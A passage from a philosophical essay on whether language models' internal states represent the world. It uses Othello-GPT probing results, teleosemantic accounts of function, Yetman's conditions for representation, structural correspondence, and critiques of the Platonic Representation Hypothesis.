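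The result also doesn't extend to every model trained on games. *Verification of the Implicit World Model in a Generative Model* (2026) compared small changes that would affect a board probe with those that would affect the predicted move, and found that they pointed in almost unrelated directions. That comparison used the activation that feeds the model's output step, by which point a model may no longer be using information about the board. But Othello-GPT itself behaves differently when trained on championship games. Cao, Hindupur and Ba (2026), in *From States to Dynamics*, cite earlier work in which that version accepted a move after one opening but rejected it after a different opening that led to the same board.

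### Whether use can choose the content

How the model uses the direction that Nanda and colleagues called "mine" shows whether it really means "black", which mutual information couldn't show. If it meant "black", adding it would give the wrong color whenever white was about to move. If white was about to move in about half the test positions, the average error would have been far above 0.10. The direction therefore means something closer to "mine". This makes sense because, as *Linear Latent World Models in Simple Transformers* (2023) points out, the rules for legal moves depend only on which discs are the player's own and which are the opponent's.

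Nanda and colleagues take the episode as a warning against projecting our preconceptions onto a model. The labels "black" and "white", which seem natural to someone looking at a board, made a linear representation look nonlinear.

Another possible meaning of "mine" is "black before odd-numbered moves and white before even-numbered ones". The two nearly always agree, but Othello players skip a turn when they have no legal move, and after a skipped turn the meanings differ. Changing the board in those positions could show which one the model uses.

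A more serious rival explanation is that the states track only what matters for the next move. In *What Has a Foundation Model Found?*, Vafa, Chang and colleagues (2025) trained several types of model on Othello, then gave them small new tasks in which the right answer depended only on the board. A model that relies on the board should treat two games alike if they have reached the same board. On a scale where 1 is perfect, a transformer trained on Othello scored 0.70 on this test, about the same as one with no Othello training (0.71). The trained models also tended to treat different boards alike when they allowed the same legal moves. When Vafa and colleagues trained a model to reconstruct the board, it often produced a wrong board that allowed exactly the same legal moves as the real one.

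These results show how the models learn new tasks, which is different from what their states already mean. The probe for "mine" reads nearly every square, including squares that don't affect the next move, which a summary of legal moves would omit. However, the interventions were scored only by legal moves, so they can't show that the model uses the color of a disc that doesn't affect which moves are legal.

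The interventions appear to create cases in which the board state is mistaken. After an intervention, the model tends to pick moves that are legal on the altered board, including some that are illegal on the real one. If the state means the board, it is false in these cases, and this explains why the model picks illegal moves.

Mistakes that arise without interference would be better evidence. Cao and colleagues found that the probability Othello-GPT gives to illegal moves rises to about 7 percent by move 58, and Nanda and colleagues' probe also becomes less accurate late in the game. Harding's test would correct the board state in those positions and check whether the illegal moves become less likely. But a mistaken board doesn't explain all illegal moves well. In *Verification of the Implicit World Model in a Generative Model*, when specially chosen sequences led models to predict illegal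 moves, the board read by the probe was closer to the truth than the prediction was.

The case for "mine" is good once we consider the training task. Training rewarded the model for predicting legal moves, and a state that tracks who owns a square helps explain how it succeeds. Chawla and colleagues' models complicate this, because the same moves can be legal in two of their games and produce a different board in each. If a model picks the wrong game, its board state can be wrong for the game that generated the moves, even though nothing in its input was misleading.

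### If the only task is predicting text

Othello is an easy case in one important way, because the 20 million random games had no physical boards and the text of a game completely determines its position. By contrast, most text is about things whose state can't be determined from text alone.

In the forum dialogue *Misrepresentation as a Barrier for Interp (Part I)*, a philosopher called Steve considers a language model that writes "the earth is flat". He thinks that if we call the sentence false, we are applying our own standard, as we would to a sentence in an encyclopedia. By the model's own standard, it may have predicted the next token well.

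A language model's training loss depends on how well it predicts the text, whether or not the text is true. Suppose a model is predicting a text by someone who believes that the earth is flat, and the next word is "flat". If the model gives "flat" a probability of 0.9, its loss is 0.15 bits. If it gives "flat" only 0.05, because the earth is round, its loss is 4.3 bits. Training on this text would push the model towards predicting the false sentence.

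It doesn't follow that the model's states are only about text. A heart helps an animal survive by pumping blood, and pumping is still its function. A state could help to predict text by tracking what the text is about. In the example, the most useful state might represent that the author believes the earth is flat. The author does believe this, so the state would be accurate even though the sentence is false.

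A reader who commented on the dialogue suggests looking for the mistake in the predictions a state leads to. Someone who takes a cow at night for a horse is wrong if they expect to see a horse when they shine a light on it, but not if they expect either animal. Similarly, if a story describes a cow in the dark, and a model's "horse" state leads it to predict "neighed" where the story has "mooed", the model is wrong by the standard of its own training. The proposal doesn't rely on history, but it assumes that the predictions already have content. That seems fair for text, because the next token shows whether a prediction was right. But the proposal treats "horse" and "horse or cow at night" as the same content if they lead to the same predictions about text.

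Models also appear able to distinguish true statements from false ones by more than their wording. Garg re-examined probes trained to detect truth in statements that compare two numbers. On statements about Spanish translations, the probes were 97 percent accurate, while a classifier that used only the wording performed at chance. Truth is therefore usable information in these models, but that doesn't give any state the function of tracking truth.

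### Functions from human feedback

Coelho Mollo and Millière argue in *The Vector Grounding Problem* (2023) that training can give a model's states functions that involve the world. They start from an old thought experiment about learning Chinese from a dictionary written only in Chinese. The dictionary defines each word with other words, and nothing connects the words to the things they name. Coelho Mollo and Millière call this missing connection referential grounding and ask what could provide it for a language model.

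Coelho Mollo and Millière think a model's internal states can have meaning if they have the right kind of causal history. They think some models' states do, particularly in models whose developers trained them further on people's judgements of their answers. Suppose people reward a model for correctly naming the capital of Australia. A state's link to the actual capital then helps explain why training preserved that state. In teleosemantic terms, the state can acquire the function of tracking the capital, and a wrong answer can be a real error. Coelho Mollo and Millière don't claim that such a model understands anything. They also deny that adding images or a robot body would be necessary or sufficient for its states to have meaning.

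In *On the Semantics of Large Language Models*, Schüle (2024) replies that this later training mainly controls the output and doesn't significantly alter the model's internal representation. He adds that earlier GPT models had similar abilities without it.

On a theory that makes function depend on history, though, a state's function can change even if the state doesn't. The two farm networks had the same weights but different functions. Schüle's objection does show that someone has to establish that feedback helped preserve the particular state. If training on text alone would have preserved it just as well, feedback explains little.

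People also reward answers they believe, even false ones. If the raters and the model share a misconception, the state behind the false answer counts as a success in training, as with the labellers who mistook cows at night for horses. A stronger case would be a model whose reward depends on the outcome itself, such as whether a program it wrote runs. Even then, the reward would favor contents about programs and wouldn't necessarily affect what the model's "horse" state means.

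### Representation without a standard of success

Yetman (2025), in *Representation in large language models*, avoids the question of function. On his account, an internal state represents a feature if four conditions hold:

1. The state carries information about the feature.
2. The system can exploit that information.
3. Exploiting it makes possible robust behavior related to the feature, meaning behavior that survives small changes in conditions.
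4. The state plays a causal role in the mechanism that produces that behavior.

Othello-GPT seems to satisfy all four conditions for "mine". The probes support the first condition, and the interventions support the second and fourth. The evidence for the third is that the model still predicts legal moves in games that start with an opening that was absent from its training data.

Yetman uses these conditions to argue that representations, and not just memorized answers, drive some of what language models do. He leaves open whether those representations are about text or about the wider world.

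He rejects Shea's link between representation and success. Someone who always holds a map of Toronto the wrong way round will reliably get lost, but it is still a map of Toronto. The example is less damaging to Shea's view than it looks, because the map's makers fixed what it represents before anyone misused it. It therefore doesn't show how a state could get its content without any history of success or design.

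Yetman's conditions rule out some contents. A map also carries information about the ink its printer had in stock, but the conditions exclude that content because the traveler does nothing that depends on the ink. The conditions don't rule out "horse or cow at night", which meets them at least as well as "horse" does. Yetman presents them as sufficient for representation, so the unit would represent both. His account helps support the claim that a model uses representations, but it doesn't provide a way to determine when a representation is wrong.

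### Content from structure

Another approach looks at relations between internal states instead of single states. A map can represent a country because distances on paper match distances on the ground, whatever caused the marks. In *Can structural correspondences ground real world representational content in Large Language Models?*, Williams (2025) asks whether language models could represent things in the same way. A structural correspondence pairs internal states with outside things so that relations among the states match relations among the things. For example, researchers have found that similarities between the activations color words produce partly match similarities between the colors.

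The idea that structure is enough for representation seems to help with models that learn only from text. In a thought experiment by Emily Bender and Alexander Koller, an octopus taps an underwater cable and learns to imitate the messages between two people on separate islands. The octopus has never come across a coconut, so it seems to have no way of representing one. But if structure is enough, it might be able to represent a coconut without ever having come across one.

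But correspondences are easy to find. Three activations that lie in order along a line match the dates of three battles, and they also match the heights of any three people of different heights. A jumbled version of the board's grid even appears when Li and colleagues plot the weights of probes trained on a random network. Like most philosophers who hold this kind of view, Williams therefore requires that the system exploit the correspondence in a way that explains how it succeeds at a task.

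An activation might also match the world only because it matches patterns in language that themselves match the world. Li, Viégas and Wattenberg note that simple counts of which words appear together contain a rough linear model of facts such as which city is each country's capital.

Earlier researchers reported that Llama-2 represents the coordinates of named places. Garg predicted coordinates from short strings of letters in the places' names and explained 61 percent of the variation worldwide. Across the worldwide and United States results, the published probes explained 63 to 77 percent of the variation that the letters left unexplained. For places within New York City, the letters explained 33 percent of the variation and the probes explained 22 to 36 percent, depending on the model. The worldwide representation therefore contains more than spelling, but these results are not good evidence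 that the models represent coordinates within New York City.

Williams concludes that text-only models may represent the world, provided someone can identify a task at which the models succeed because of the correspondence. Text-only training again makes this difficult, because the tasks seem to be about text. Adding structure gives a theory more to work with but does not settle what the model is supposed to do.

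### The Platonic Representation Hypothesis

The most ambitious claim based on structure is the Platonic Representation Hypothesis, which Minyoung Huh and colleagues proposed in 2024. It holds that as different models get more capable, their representations converge on a shared statistical model of reality. The name refers to Plato's theory that the things we see are shadows of a deeper reality.

Much of the evidence came from comparing models of images with models of text. The researchers took 1,024 pictures with matching texts. For each picture, they found the ten others whose activations were closest in an image model, and they did the same for the texts in a language model. The score was the fraction of neighbors that matched, so four matches out of ten gave 0.4. Scores were higher for more capable language models.

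Gröger and colleagues (2026), in *Revisiting the Platonic Representation Hypothesis*, showed that the size of a network can inflate measures of similarity, because larger networks offer more ways for two sets of activations to match by accident. To correct for this, they shuffled the inputs to remove any real match and used the similarity that remained as a baseline. According to the summary in *What Converges in the Platonic Representation Hypothesis?* (2026), this correction largely removed the upward trend in similarity for three measures that compare the overall arrangement of activations. The trend remained for measures based on nearest neighbors, though the distances between those neighbors didn't match.

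Chawla and colleagues' experiment shows how much of a measured similarity can be accidental. They trained a model on ordinary Othello and on a version with scrambled names for the squares, then compared the probes' directions for the two games. The similarity was 0.03 before any adjustment and 0.98 after the best possible rotation. Random directions rotated into their best possible match reach 0.68. The shared structure is real in this case, but establishing that requires comparing 0.98 with 0.68.

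Gröger and colleagues proposed a more modest "Aristotelian" version of the hypothesis, in which models come to agree on which inputs are close to each other. Even this agreement was limited when *Back into Plato's Cave* (2026) repeated the comparison with up to a million pictures and texts. The link between agreement and ability weakened, and the overlap in neighbors was around 1 percent. The models do share something, since the overlap expected by chance in a set of a million is about 0.001 percent. In *From Plato to Aristotle*, Shi, Han and colleagues (2026) write that overlap between neighbors is close to the weakest kind of agreement, while the hypothesis is that models reach the strongest kind.

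Better measurements could strengthen the evidence for convergence, but Gilad Landau and Aviv Keren argue in *The Concept of Representation in ML* that similarity between models, however great, can't establish what they represent. Similarity shows that two systems organize their inputs alike. It doesn't show why a state has one content rather than another, or which of its occurrences are mistakes. Landau and Keren accept that models may converge on useful shared structure, but think a claim about reality also needs an account of what the states do in particular tasks.

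The same goes for agreement between models trained on a single game. *Revisiting the Othello World Model Hypothesis* (Yuan and Søgaard, 2025) reports that seven language models trained on Othello learned very similar features of the board. This makes it less likely that the original result was a quirk of one model. But if all seven had the same state for "mine", that state would also match "black before odd-numbered moves and white before even-numbered ones", except perhaps after a skipped turn.

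A hundred networks trained on the same pictures of horses and cows might all mistake cows in the dark for horses, so agreement between networks doesn't show that they are right. The two farm networks are an even clearer case. Any measure of similarity gives them a perfect score, but if content depends on function, only one of them is wrong when it responds to a cow at night.
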